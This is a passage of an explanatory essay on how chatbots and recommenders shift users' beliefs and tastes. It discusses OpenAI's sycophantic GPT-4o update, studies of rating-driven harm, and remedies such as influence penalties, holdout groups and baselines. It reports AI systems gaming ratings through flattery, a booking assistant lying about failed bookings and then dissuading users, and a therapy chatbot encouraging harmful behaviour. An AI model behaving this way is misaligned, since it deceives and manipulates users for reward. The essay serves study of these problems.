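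Before the launch, some expert testers said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because users in small trials seemed to like the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals were clearly different from those it wanted.

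This is good evidence that ratings can reward behaviour a developer doesn't want. It is weaker evidence about drift, because OpenAI did not report measuring whether users' beliefs or preferences changed. The company also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and block a launch over behaviour problems even if trials with users look good. However, a later study of Anthropic's Claude suggests that the problem with ratings remains. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

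In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes chose the more harmful reply. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues note that the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed.

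The market may not push companies to make chatbots ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that participants in their experiment wanted more sycophancy than ordinary models already provided, and participants preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o. One explanation they suggest is that companies have already matched the level of sycophancy that users like. If so, companies would still have an incentive to make chatbots flattering, but only up to that level.

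### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to penalize influence during training. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limiting both a system's influence at each step and its total influence over time. In the jazz example, a limit of 0.05 per period would slow the rise in taste for jazz but still let it reach 0.5, while a total limit of 0.1 would stop it at 0.3. Either limit requires a good estimate of how much of the change the app caused.

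Penalising bad behaviour instead of influence is also difficult. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into training, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

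Shortening the period over which a system maximises its reward removes its incentive to change people slowly. This doesn't help when influencing people raises the reward immediately. Clickbait gets the next click even if it makes users trust the platform less later, and Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour even when training covered only a single reply.

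Training a system on results over a longer period takes into account the eventual harm from clickbait, but it also gives the system more time to increase its reward by changing its users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on withdrawing the model update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but it could reward influence that they end up approving of.

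It can also be hard to make a system truly short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Randomised holdout groups can measure the app's influence on taste. Once taste for jazz settles at 0.5, the app plays 60% jazz. If it plays only 30% to a random group of listeners, their taste falls to 0.35 in the next period. Dividing the difference in taste between the groups (0.15) by the difference in content (0.3) gives a k of 0.5. With 1,000 people per group and an SD of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.57.

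Holdout data can also weaken the feedback loop. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can still work when the population is more sensitive if some of the data don't respond to the model. Suppose the app uses one estimate for everyone, and a fifth of its training data come from listeners it plays no jazz to. Taste among the other listeners would then settle at 0.43 instead of 0.5.

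A temporary experiment can have lasting effects on a recommender. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how showing people more of a neglected kind of content produces new data about who likes it. The recommender may keep showing it to them after the experiment ends, so a lasting rise in clicks might come from the new data rather than a change in taste. Researchers can check whether tastes changed by showing the treatment and control groups the same content for a while afterwards.

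It also makes sense to ask people whether they welcome the change. Their answer can depend on when they are asked, because someone like Bob would object beforehand and approve afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also describe users who later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. Asking people before the change, soon after it and again after a break from the system would at least reveal whether their answers change.

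Letting users choose how a chatbot behaves is less promising. Ibrahim and colleagues found that giving people a choice between neutral, challenging and sycophantic chatbots didn't reduce their preference for sycophancy.

### Is any baseline neutral?

Penalties and holdout groups both require choosing what to compare the system with. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier than others. Random recommendations aren't neutral either, since users tend to follow them too, according to evidence cited in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025).

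The jazz example shows how much the choice matters. All three comparisons below concern the same app, which has raised the listener's taste to 0.5:

| Comparison | Taste settles at | Induced drift |
|---|---|---|
| The app plays no jazz | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The app picks equally from five genres, including jazz | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The app plays exactly as much jazz as the listener currently wants | 0.4 | 0.1 |

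The last row is the most awkward case for anyone looking for a neutral system, because that app only follows the listener's wishes and still doubles their taste for jazz compared with playing none.

The measurements are still meaningful despite this objection, because the app raises taste in all of these comparisons and a randomised experiment can estimate each difference. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should be especially cautious about influence where a baseline is hard to define.

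The objection is more serious for penalties, because a penalty pulls people towards the baseline the designer chose. A penalty based on the first row would discourage the app from introducing anyone to jazz, including listeners who would be glad to discover it, while one based on the last row would treat a doubling of taste as normal.
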